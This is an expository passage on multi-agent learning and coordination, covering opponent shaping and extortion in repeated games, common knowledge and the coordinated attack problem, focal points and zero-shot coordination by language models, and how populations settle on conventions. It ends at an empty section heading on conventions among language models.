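The method's weak point is that a LOLA agent, in its basic form, needs the other agent's exact strategy and payoffs. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to estimate the strategy from behaviour, in a game where players should leave each other's coins alone. Having to estimate it reduced the share of collected coins that matched the player's own colour from around 80 per cent to around 60.

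LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Each then tries to steer the other without allowing for being steered itself. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a more consistent version of LOLA, calls this "arrogant". In their experiments, Foerster and colleagues found no incentive for an arms race in which each agent models the other's model of itself. When they gave one agent this extra level, both did slightly worse than two ordinary LOLA agents. They left open whether an adversary built to exploit LOLA would succeed.

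### From extortion to cooperation

It is odd that LOLA agents cooperate, since each seeks its own advantage and is wrong about the other. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation that starts from extortion.

A shaper does best against a naive learner by rewarding it for cooperating while keeping most of the gains for itself. Meulemans and colleagues found that shapers learn to do this even if they start out always defecting, because they can observe that the learner responds to their actions.

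If two such extortioners meet and neither changes its rule, they end up defecting against each other, though each could earn more by giving in to the other. If both are still learning, each therefore has a reason to cooperate more, and the pressure each puts on the other moves both away from extortion.

Shapers need both naive learners and other shapers as partners to learn to cooperate. In the simulations, groups made up only of shapers kept defecting against one another, since none of them could watch another agent learn quickly in response to its actions. In mixed groups, the naive learners gave shapers a reason to move from defection to extortion, and the other shapers a reason to move from extortion to cooperation.

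A LOLA agent gets both pressures from the opponent it imagines. This opponent learns naively but starts from the real partner's current strategy, so it still resembles that partner after one step. When Meulemans and colleagues had LOLA agents look many steps ahead, the imagined opponent became less like the real one and cooperation broke down. The agents had learned to extort rather than simply defect, since a new naive learner trained against one of them gave in to extortion. The two LOLA agents had done badly together because each was trying to extort the other.

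### An experiment without labels

These simulations divided agents into shapers and naive learners from the start. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, asked whether one agent could take both roles. Their agents were small neural networks that chose each action based on the whole game so far. Such a network can learn in context, meaning it adapts to its opponent during a game while its internal settings, or weights, stay the same. Training changes the weights between games. An agent can therefore act as a naive learner within a game and learn over many games to shape others that adapt in the same way.

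The agents played prisoner's dilemma games of 100 rounds. Each agent got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other got −1. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent. The other half were against fixed strategies based only on the previous round, with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they had, so they had to work it out from the opponent's moves.

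Weis and colleagues repeated the training from ten random starting points, called seeds, and with two learning methods. One, a standard method, treats other agents as part of the environment. The other, inspired by embedded universal predictive intelligence, trains a network to predict the whole course of play, including its own actions. Agents trained with either method came to cooperate with each other.

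Agents defected instead of cooperating when Weis and colleagues either removed the random strategies or told each agent at the start of a game whom it was facing. Without varied opponents, an agent gains little from learning to adapt during a game. An agent that is told whom it faces has no need to adapt, because it knows the right response from the first round. In both cases, the agent doesn't adapt during the game, so the other agent cannot shape its behavior.

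The labels were unusually informative because they gave the exact probabilities each fixed opponent would use. The result therefore doesn't imply that cooperation would suffer if agents knew only one another's names or owners.

Weis and colleagues also tested the explanation one step at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against the random strategies. It learned to recognise an opponent's strategy within a game and play a best response to it.
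2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its habit of adapting.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within games and then from one game to the next.

The third step was less reliable with the standard learning method. Agents using it also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later returned to mutual defection.

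### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, studied shaping in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. In the baseline, two copies of the model learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, each treating the other as fixed. In the main experiment, one copy was a shaper. The two played five episodes of 20 rounds each, and the ordinary learner updated after every episode. The shaper saw a running count of all results so far and updated only after the fifth episode, to raise its total payoff over all five. It could therefore learn how its behaviour in one episode affected its partner in the next, without access to the partner's weights or learning rule.

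The table gives average payoffs per round in games played after training. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each does best by going straight while the other swerves.

| Game | Baseline, each agent | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** (payoffs 4, 3, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
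| **Stag hunt** | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, changed payoff** | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper exploited its partner almost completely. The partner earned 0.10, though it could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting. This goes beyond the extortion Press and Dyson described, in which cooperating is the partner's best response. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest. In matching pennies, the partner could likewise have averaged zero by tossing a coin, but it became so predictable that it lost nearly every round.

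The shaper's extra information doesn't explain these results. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a count of the results within each episode, both agents in the prisoner's dilemma still ended up defecting. Starting out less trusting didn't help the partner either, since shapers earned at least 3.95 even from partners that initially cooperated only a quarter of the time.

The same method helped both sides in the last two games. In the stag hunt, nine in ten baseline pairs learned to hunt hares, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt the stag. In the changed prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave the shaper a payoff of 6 instead of 3. This made mutual cooperation the shaper's best outcome, and the shaper led its partner to cooperate. A purely generous shaper might have done less well. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding the shaper with the sum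 of both payoffs, but in the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperated and its partner defected.

These results all come from one small model that gave one-word answers in two-action games. Every shaper faced an ordinary learner, so the experiments don't show how two shaping language models would affect each other.

### How far the cooperative result reaches

The agents in the experiment by Weis and colleagues were recurrent networks with 128 internal units, and they played one game with two actions. VentureBeat, a technology news site, mistakenly described them as language models and presented the experiment as a blueprint for companies that deploy many AI agents. Weis and colleagues expect the result to carry over to large language models, because those also adapt in context and learn from varied data. That is a reasonable conjecture, but they didn't test it.

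In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open language models by ordinary reinforcement learning in three games, including a prisoner's dilemma with neutral names for the actions. All the models became greedy, even those that had started out fairly cooperative. Mixing in earlier versions of the same agent as opponents didn't help, and payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma stayed at 1.0. This suggests that some kinds of variety are not enough to produce cooperation, but it doesn't refute Weis and colleagues, because earlier versions of one agent are probably much more alike than random strategies are.

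Agents learned to cooperate when Piche and colleagues added a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. The method reinforces actions that help an agent's partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and discourages them when it has done worse. This raised the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma to 2.96. But the method uses the partner's rewards during training, which a rival company would be unlikely to share. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and with a different model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down into malformed text.

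Another problem for the explanation based on mixed groups is that a different team only partly replicated the work behind it. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the 2024 method of Meulemans and colleagues, which had no public code. Their version learned to shape naive learners, as the original had, but did not reproduce the training in mixed groups. The failure may be due to a missing detail, so it is only weak evidence against the explanation.

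Even if the explanation is right, the result depends on which agents are in the population. Weis and colleagues set the share of games against random strategies at half, but nobody sets that share among agents that different firms build and release. A population of similar agents would resemble the version of the experiment that ended in defection.

### When shapers exploit and when they cooperate

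In a stag hunt, an agent that shapes its partner's learning can get its best outcome only if the partner also does well, so shaping helps both. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the shaper's best outcome is bad for the partner, and the result depends on how the partner can respond.

The learned rule of Lee and colleagues, for example, averaged 3.96 against a naive learner, which got 0.90, and 2.93 against copies of itself. The rule seems to exploit naive learners and cooperate with its copies, but this is poor evidence that selfish shapers learn to cooperate by themselves. When copies met during training, Lee and colleagues credited each with the average of the two payoffs, which removed the dilemma because mutual cooperation gives the highest average.

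Shapers that have trained only against naive learners do badly against each other. Lee and colleagues ran a tournament that included two such programs, M-FOS and SHAPER. In the prisoner's dilemma, they averaged 3.88 and 3.53 against a naive learner but only 1.42 and 1.35 against each other. In the game of chicken, both had learned that going straight makes a naive learner swerve. When they met, they crashed in most rounds and averaged 0.06 and 0.26, though either could have scored at least 1 by swerving.

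An agent can protect itself by rewarding cooperation and punishing greed. Piche and colleagues froze an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, then trained a new agent to earn as much as possible against the frozen one. The new agent learned to cooperate. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, fared worse when set to low reasoning effort. In a game where players divided coins, the coins were worth more to the player with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand. A learner sometimes told the model that scissors beat rock, and the model accepted this and let the learner take the larger share.

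Shaping can leave even a naive partner better off. In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, naive learners averaged −1.99 against each other but −1.54 against a LOLA agent, which got −1.28. But in Garcia Segura and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the partner's payoff fell from 1 to 0.10. That partner kept cooperating even at the lower payoff, and a shaper has to share the gains only with a partner that would otherwise stop cooperating.

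## Common knowledge and focal points

An agent needs many rounds to shape what its partner learns, but the two drivers on the narrow road may meet only once. They want the same thing, but keeping left and keeping right are equally good, so each has to guess which side the other expects. A population that keeps playing may settle on one side over time, while drivers who meet once have to rely on what they both already know.

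### Knowing and common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If everyone knows the fact but one of the later conditions may fail, the agents have only mutual knowledge. Suppose two drivers each read, alone at home, a new law that everyone must keep left. Both know the rule, but if the first driver doubts that the second has read it, keeping left still looks risky. The first driver may also doubt that the second knows that the first has read it, and so on.

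*Common knowledge revisited* discusses an old puzzle that shows what the later levels add. Ann and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks whether either knows if their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. He asks again, and both say yes.

Ann and Bob could each see a muddy forehead, so both already knew what the father announced. But Ann didn't know that Bob knew it, because if her own forehead were clean, he would see no mud at all. After the announcement, she could work out that if Bob had seen no mud, he would have known at once that he was the muddy one. When he answered "no", she could therefore conclude that she was muddy too, and Bob could reason the same way about her. If the father had whispered the same sentence to each child separately, neither could have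 learned anything from the other's answer.

Common knowledge consists of infinitely many facts. A public announcement establishes them all at once because everyone hears it and sees the others hear it. Common knowledge is much harder to acquire for agents who can only send each other private messages.

### The coordinated attack problem

Two generals are camped on opposite hills with an enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone is destroyed. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack without hearing from the other. The computer scientist Jim Gray formalised this problem in 1978. Machines in databases and networks face it when they must act together within a limited time over an unreliable link. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first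 problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

General A sends General B a plan to attack at dawn. If it arrives, B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A won't risk attacking. B sends a confirmation. If that arrives, A knows that B knows, but B can't be sure of this, so A must confirm that it arrived. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, but its sender can't be sure it was delivered.

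No plan avoids this problem. Suppose a plan existed under which the generals sometimes attack and never attack alone. Among the cases in which they attack, consider one with the fewest delivered messages. Call the general who sent the last delivered message A and the other B. A cannot tell whether that message arrived, so A attacks even if it is lost. B must then attack in that case too, or A would attack alone. The generals would therefore attack with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. The only exception would be if they attacked with no messages delivered, which they do not plan to do.

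In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved the general principle behind this. If a plan never lets a general attack alone, then whenever the generals attack, their attack is common knowledge. But when a channel may lose any message, sending messages over it cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been so without them. Under a correct plan, therefore, neither general ever attacks. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that, in game-theoretic terms, no mechanism can guarantee a coordinated attack.

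### The electronic mail game

The generals insist on certainty, and one might expect agents who only maximise their average payoff to do better. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, gave an example in which they don't. Two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose A or B. A is the right choice with probability .51 and B with probability .49, the figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Both players gain if they make the right choice together, and a player who chooses B alone always loses:

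| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **A, when A is right** | 2, 2 | 0, −4 |
| **B, when A is right** | −4, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A, when B is right** | 0, 0 | 0, −4 |
| **B, when B is right** | −4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only Lizzi learns which choice is right. If it is B, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's. Each computer then confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until one fails to arrive. Suppose each message has a 1 per cent chance of failing, so that the computers typically exchange dozens. Each player then sees how many messages her own computer has sent, and chooses.

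When A is right, Lizzi can't do better than A, so assume she chooses it. The rest follows step by step:

1. Joanna has received nothing. Either A is right, or B is right and the first message failed. The first explanation is about 99 per cent likely, so she chooses A.
2. Lizzi knows that B is right, but her computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message failed or Joanna's confirmation did. Her own message went first, so it is slightly the likelier culprit, at 50.25 per cent. In that case Joanna has received nothing and chooses A. Choosing B would therefore earn Lizzi at most .4975 × 2 − .5025 × 4, or about −1, and choosing A earns 0. She chooses A.
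3. Joanna has received one message, and her confirmation has brought no reply. It is slightly more likely than not that Lizzi is in the position just described and will choose A, so Joanna chooses A too.

The same reasoning applies after four messages or four hundred. Both players know that B is right, and both know that both know it, yet neither chooses B. They average 1.02, about half of what they could have earned. The result doesn't depend on the odd rule that computers reply automatically forever. *Faulty Communication* obtains similar results with more realistic timing and with more than two players.

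### Acting on a high shared probability

Few people with dozens of confirmations on the screen would choose A. In the guessing game, most people reason roughly two steps ahead, and players who stop that early don't extend the doubt about the first message to the fortieth. They choose B and usually earn 2.

Fully rational players can do well too if they have the right kind of shared belief. In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced knowledge in the definition of common knowledge with belief to a set degree, such as 99 per cent, so that everyone is at least 99 per cent sure of a thing, everyone is at least 99 per cent sure that everyone is, and so on. Suppose Joanna's computer sends no confirmations. Lizzi chooses B whenever B is right, and Joanna chooses B if the single message arrives. When B is right, Lizzi expects .99 × 2 − .01 × 4 = 1.94 from choosing it, so she has no reason to switch.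 Joanna has no reason to switch either, because she knows that a message means B is right. Over both cases Lizzi averages 1.97 and Joanna 1.99.

Oddly, the confirmations caused the problem. Without them, Lizzi is always 99 per cent sure that her message arrived, but when she expects a confirmation and none comes, her confidence falls below 50 per cent.

However, Lizzi acts alone once in every hundred times that B is right. Whether she should accept this risk depends on the stakes. If choosing B alone lost her 1,000 instead of 4, she would need to be more than 99.8 per cent sure of Joanna, and a channel that loses one message in a hundred would not be reliable enough. Generals who accept some risk face a similar choice. In 1992, George Varghese and Nancy Lynch studied plans with a random element. General A secretly draws a number between 1 and *r* and includes it in the messages, and each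 general attacks only if the exchange has reached that many levels of confirmation. The generals' levels never differ by more than one, so whichever messengers the enemy captures, the chance that only one general attacks is at most 1/*r*. No plan that guarantees an attack when every message arrives can do much better. Reducing the risk to 1 per cent therefore takes about a hundred rounds.

### Solutions that stand out

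Even with common knowledge of the game, the two drivers would still not know which side to choose. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often solve such problems by finding a focal point, a solution that each expects the others to expect because it stands out. He asked 42 people to name heads or tails, and they succeeded only if they named the same side as their partner. Thirty-six chose heads, so two of the 42 picked at random would match about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for coin tosses. Heads has the same payoff as tails but comes first in the phrase "heads or tails".

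Open questions give a better idea of how much people adjust to one another. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people in the United States 12 such questions, which included naming a city, a colour and a positive number. When people could answer as they liked, two of them gave the same answer 14 per cent of the time. This rose to 31 per cent when they could earn a bonus by matching a stranger, and fell to 4 per cent when they could earn it by differing. So people do more than name their favourites. But with no conversation and so many possible answers, those trying to match still failed more than two-thirds of the time.

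Focal points also work much less well once the players' interests differ even slightly. In one experiment in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008), players chose between two options, X and Y, for money. When a match paid each player $5, most chose X, and the choices implied that two random players would match 64 per cent of the time. When a match on X instead paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, and a match on Y did the reverse, the rate fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from tossing coins.

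Level-*k* reasoning offers an explanation. A player who thinks the partner leans towards the partner's own favourite will give up ten cents to match it. When both players do this, their choices don't match. With differences of $1 and $5, giving way cost more, and most players chose their own favourite. Matching rates were 46 and 47 per cent. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes made people choose the salient label more often when payoffs were equal, but had no effect on coordination when they were unequal.

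### Why agents trained together fail with strangers

Programs can coordinate perfectly with the partner they trained with and hardly at all with anyone else. Agents usually learn a cooperative game through self-play, which means playing with copies of themselves. Robots trained this way to pass each other learn to swerve left in some training runs and right in others. Robots from the same run never collide, but those from different runs crash half the time, as *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) explains. Zero-shot coordination means working well with a partner without having practiced together.

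The cause is symmetry in the robots' game. Swapping left and right everywhere leaves the game unchanged, so the rules favour neither side and each run settles on one by chance. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrated this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and gets a reward of 1 with its training partner. A stranger has probably settled on a different one, so their expected reward together is 1/9, or about 0.11.

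Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called other-play, which shuffles the labels of equivalent options differently for each partner during training. An agent that pulls "lever three" then matches its partner only one time in nine, but the 0.9 lever keeps its label because no other lever is equivalent to it. Both agents learn to pull that lever and get 0.9 with any new partner trained the same way.

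Other-play, an early method, has two weaknesses that later methods partly share. The designer has to know the symmetries in advance. Also, as *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out, agents that learn to avoid arbitrary conventions, such as driving on the left, do badly with partners who use them.

### Language models as strangers

Language models have already learned what people call things before they play a game, so they can use focal points that other-play has to ignore. Ballestero and colleagues put their 12 questions to 16 models as well. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58 per cent of the time when they had no reason to match, and 72 per cent when they were asked to match, more than double the human rate. The models changed their answers in order to match. When asked for any positive number, they said "1" about 6 per cent of the time,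 but when asked to match, they said it 79 per cent of the time.

Similarity hurts agents when they should spread out, as the El Farol bar showed. Copies that were supposed to choose differently still made the same choice 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found the same difference between matching and spreading out in single-round games where each model knew its partner was a copy. Most models did better than the equilibrium benchmark when the copies had to match, but several smaller models came close to the worst possible result when they had to choose different actions. In games between two teams of two or three agents, with three actions to choose from, nearly every model fell below the benchmark. The two strongest models, which did best with one partner, did not take part in the team games.

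Different models agree less than copies of the same model do, and what stands out to a model may not stand out to a person. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people who had answered matching questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where the models tended to pick whatever was in the middle. More reasoning didn't help the models, and sometimes led to an arbitrary choice such as the first item in a shuffled list. Asking them for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above.

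Models can also treat something as a focal point when it isn't one. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light for free, or give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If both knew what the light meant, they would earn 10. But "on" could mean either animal, and strangers who guess at its meaning average 0, so Alice should remove the wall, which guarantees them 5.

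Most of the models used the light instead. Gemini 3 Pro found no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, but chose "on" for the cat because "on" usually maps to the first option. GPT-5.2 treated "on" as the natural signal for the dog. Other models put the animals in alphabetical order, which gives the opposite result in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*. GPT-5.2 did worse when it knew more about its partner. It removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time with an unspecified partner, but only 5 per cent when told that its partner was an identical copy. It then switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information even for a copy.

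Hayler and colleagues gave both agents a short text that ruled out arbitrary conventions, and the models then reliably removed the wall. But in games where the players could have worked out a convention during play, the models stuck to the safe option.

### Programs that adapt to a stranger

Newer models do far better in richer games if they can test their ideas first. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model up to two hours to write a program that would play well with unknown partners. The model could test the program only by pairing it with a copy of itself. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs. In one kitchen of Overcooked V2, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 154 with their training partners and −55 with strangers. Programs by GPT-6 Astra scored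 138 with copies of themselves and 137 with programs from separate runs. Programs by different models also worked together, and the best pairing was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. Some programs signalled a convention, noticed when their partner departed from it and settled on another. Other-play agents cannot do this.

Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain these results, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the game's six standard kitchens and the programs also did well in two new ones. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data may still account for part of the models' success. Weaker models did worse, and even a strong one, Claude Opus 5, fell from 209 to 120 with unfamiliar partners in one kitchen. The results also don't show that newer models have mastered the cat-and-dog game, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

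Agents can also coordinate by sharing a convention in writing. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. Specialised neural networks scored about 24 out of 25 when paired with networks from other training runs, and Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored about 20. But when paired with a bot that follows the conventions of human players, the networks scored less than 6, while Fable's programs scored 15, and 20 after the model had read a description of those conventions.

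### When starting beliefs differ

Agents from different builders may each see a different solution as the obvious one. Aharon and colleagues point out that a game need not have a unique focal point if what stands out most to one player doesn't stand out to the other. Hayler and colleagues gave an example with several levers, where one had a slightly higher payoff than the rest and another had a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either lever would have worked if both models had chosen it.

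Game theorists usually assume a common prior, meaning that agents start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have observed since. Nothing ensures this when rival companies build the agents. Suppose one company's driving program has learned mostly from roads where people keep right, and is 95 per cent sure that a stranger will do so. Another company's program is 95 per cent sure that a stranger will keep left. With the payoffs of the narrow road, each expects .95 × 1 − .05 × 10 = 0.45 from setting out, which is more than the 0 it would get by staying at home. Both therefore set out, one keeping right and the other left, and they are certain to crash. If both had been unsure which side to expect, they would have stayed at home.

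The builders could settle the matter before release by agreeing on a convention, or on how their agents should form beliefs about strangers. Agreeing on a general method may not be enough, because two solutions can be equally good by the same method. Other-play has this problem, so it also needs a shared rule for breaking ties. The builders must also choose which agreement to make. If each would gain a little from having its own convention adopted, they face the same problem as the players with the extra ten cents, but unlike those players, they can talk first and perhaps bind themselves to the result.

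## How a population settles on a convention

Companies can agree on a convention before they release their agents, but most conventions arise without anyone choosing them. Bertrand Russell pointed out that elders who had no language could hardly have met to agree on what to call a cow (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention*, 2007). David Hume gave the example of two men who row a boat in time with each other without having promised anything. David Lewis built on Hume's account in *Convention* (1969), and philosophers still start from Lewis's definition.

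### Lewis's definition

Lewis considered a population whose members keep facing the same kind of situation, such as meeting another car. Something they regularly do in that situation is a convention if these conditions hold in almost every instance:

1. Almost everyone conforms to it.
2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform.
3. Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
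4. Almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform, provided almost everyone else does.
5. There is an alternative, incompatible with the first, about which almost everyone would have the same preference if almost everyone conformed to it instead.
6. All of this is common knowledge in the population.

Driving on the left in Britain meets all six conditions. Eating fails the fifth, because people have no alternative to it. Brushing one's teeth to prevent decay is worth doing whatever others do, so it isn't a convention either. According to *Defining convention*, a set of course notes, brushing can become a convention where a community has adopted a standard such as fresh breath.

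The fourth condition requires each agent to want the others to conform, as well as wanting to conform itself. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium but not a convention, because each agent would much rather the other cooperated. Hunters who all settle for hares also fail this condition, because a hunter with a hare doesn't care what the others hunt.

A convention can survive even when some people want to replace it. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, and those who wanted to change sides still kept left. They met the fourth condition, which concerns only what they preferred when everyone else kept left. The third condition, that people's preferences be roughly the same, is more of a problem. Two groups may each badly want their own language to be the common one, yet the language they end up sharing still seems conventional. Lewis dropped this condition from his revised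 definition in 1975.

People may also follow a convention without knowing of any alternative. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated community whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. Other languages are possible, so the fifth condition holds, but the members don't know this, so the sixth fails. By Lewis's definition, then, their language isn't conventional. That seems wrong, since their language persists, like any other, because each speaker gains by using the words the others use. A weaker definition avoids the problem by requiring that an alternative exist but not that anyone know of it. A convention is then one of several possible regularities, kept up because each agent gains by conforming when the others do. Programs can have conventions in this sense even if they have no common knowledge.

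### The naming game

The naming game is a simple model of how a convention can arise without a leader or a vote. Luc Steels, a researcher in artificial intelligence, devised an early version in 1995, and Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues published the standard one in 2006. Agents need a common name for some object. Each has a list of names, which is empty at first, and the game repeats four steps:

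1. Pick two agents at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker says a name picked at random from its list. If the list is empty, it invents a name and adds it.
3. If the hearer has that name on its list, both agents delete all their other names.
4. If the hearer doesn't have it, the hearer adds it.

With four agents, a game might go like this:

| Round | Speaker and hearer | Name | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
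|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | blik (new) | blik | blik | – | – |
| 2 | C to D | dax (new) | blik | blik | dax | dax |
| 3 | B to C | blik | blik | blik | dax, blik | dax |
| 4 | D to C | dax | blik | blik | dax | dax |
| 5 | C to A | dax | blik, dax | blik | dax | dax |
| 6 | A to D | dax | dax | blik | dax | dax |
| 7 | A to B | dax | dax | blik, dax | dax | dax |
| 8 | D to B | dax | dax | dax | dax | dax |

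After round 3, "blik" was on three lists and "dax" on two, but "dax" won. If A had spoken to C in round 4, C would have deleted "dax" instead, and "blik" would probably have won. The rules favour neither name, so the outcome depends on chance. No agent knows what the whole group is doing or tries to make everyone agree, yet large simulated populations also end up with a single name. Agents invent names in an early phase, and the names then spread and compete over a longer one.

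### Why a worse convention can last

The names in this game are all equally good, but even when one convention is better than another, it doesn't always win. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), the economist H. Peyton Young modelled agents who look at a random sample of recent choices, play a best response to it, and occasionally make a mistake.

Suppose pairs of firms exchange documents in either an old format or a new one. The new format is better if both use it, but a firm that uses it alone has to redo the work:

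| | Other uses old | Other uses new |
|---|---|---|
| **Old** | 2, 2 | 1, −2 |
| **New** | −2, 1 | 3, 3 |

If a share *p* of the other firms use the new format, a firm earns 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2 on average by using it too, and 2(1 − *p*) + *p* = 2 − *p* by using the old one. The new format is therefore better only if more than two-thirds of the others use it.

Suppose each firm checks ten of the last thirty choices. If everyone has been using the old format, a firm switches only when its sample contains at least seven uses of the new one, so it takes seven mistakes to start a change. If everyone has been using the new format, four mistakes are enough, because a sample that includes all four contains only six uses of the new format. If the next few firms happen to sample those four mistakes, they choose the old format too, and it then replaces the new one in the record without any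 further mistakes.

If one choice in a hundred is a mistake, the chance that any particular four choices are all mistakes is one in a hundred million, and for seven it is one in a hundred trillion. As a rough guide, the population abandons the new format about a million times more readily than the old one. In the long run it spends nearly all its time with the old format, where each firm earns 2 instead of the 3 it would earn with the new one.

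Young proved that as mistakes become rarer, the share of time the population spends in one convention approaches 100 per cent, provided each agent samples a small enough part of the record. In symmetric games with two agents and two actions, this is the risk-dominant convention, whose action is a best response for an agent who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. At those odds, the old format earns an average of 1.5 and the new one 0.5.

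The long run can be extremely long, so which convention a population has at any given time may depend mostly on its history. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites survey data, discussed by Young in 1996, on how landowners and labourers in more than 300 Indian villages divided the crop. Almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages, even those with similar soil, rainfall and landholdings.

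### How a committed minority tips a convention

Young's agents overturn conventions by accident, but a group of agents can also do it on purpose. Centola, Becker and colleagues tested this in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), with ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. Members were paired with different partners over many rounds and earned money when both gave the same name to a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, people working for the researchers began using the same alternative in every round, whatever their partners did. When these dissenters made up less than a quarter of the group, the old name survived. When they made up at least a quarter (six people in a group of 24), most of the others switched.

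The change is sudden because each person who switches makes the next switch more likely. Suppose everyone except the dissenters uses whichever name most of their last five partners used. If a quarter of the group are dissenters, about 10 per cent of the others will have met the new name at least three times in five and will switch. That raises the new name's share to about 33 per cent, which leads about 20 per cent of the others to use it, and the share keeps growing until everyone uses it. If only a tenth are dissenters, fewer than 1 per cent of the others switch at first, and the new name's share levels off at about 11 per cent.

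The tipping point in this example is between 16 and 17 per cent, but it depends on how many past partners people remember. If they remembered only the last one, any committed minority would win eventually. If they remembered hundreds, the committed minority would need to be nearly half the group.

In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated how memory, movement and network structure change the critical share of committed agents. They placed agents on a grid or on a small-world network, where most links are local and a few are long. An ordinary agent adopts whichever of two conventions has been more common among its neighbours over the current step and a set number of past steps. Committed agents never change their convention, but they may swap places with an ordinary neighbour. Shymanski and colleagues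 defined the tipping point as the share of committed agents at which half the population uses the new convention by the end of the simulation.

Movement made the most difference. Committed agents had to make up about 25 per cent of the population when they stayed in place, but only about a tenth of that when they moved even slightly. On a grid where agents have four neighbours and no memory, an ordinary agent switches only when at least three of its neighbours use the new convention. Committed agents who move eventually surround someone in this way by chance, which scattered ones who stay in place may never do. The agents they convert can then help convert others.

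Longer memory raised the tipping point, though each additional step of memory had less effect. The tipping point differed little between grid and small-world networks, or across populations of 100 to 1,600 agents. Mobile dissenters needed to make up a larger share of the population when each agent had more neighbours, because they had more agents to outweigh.

The tipping point also fell when the simulation ran for longer. In most settings the committed agents always won if they had enough time, so the measured tipping point partly reflects when the researchers stopped. The experiment with people was short, so a smaller minority might have succeeded in a longer one.

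### Conventions among language models

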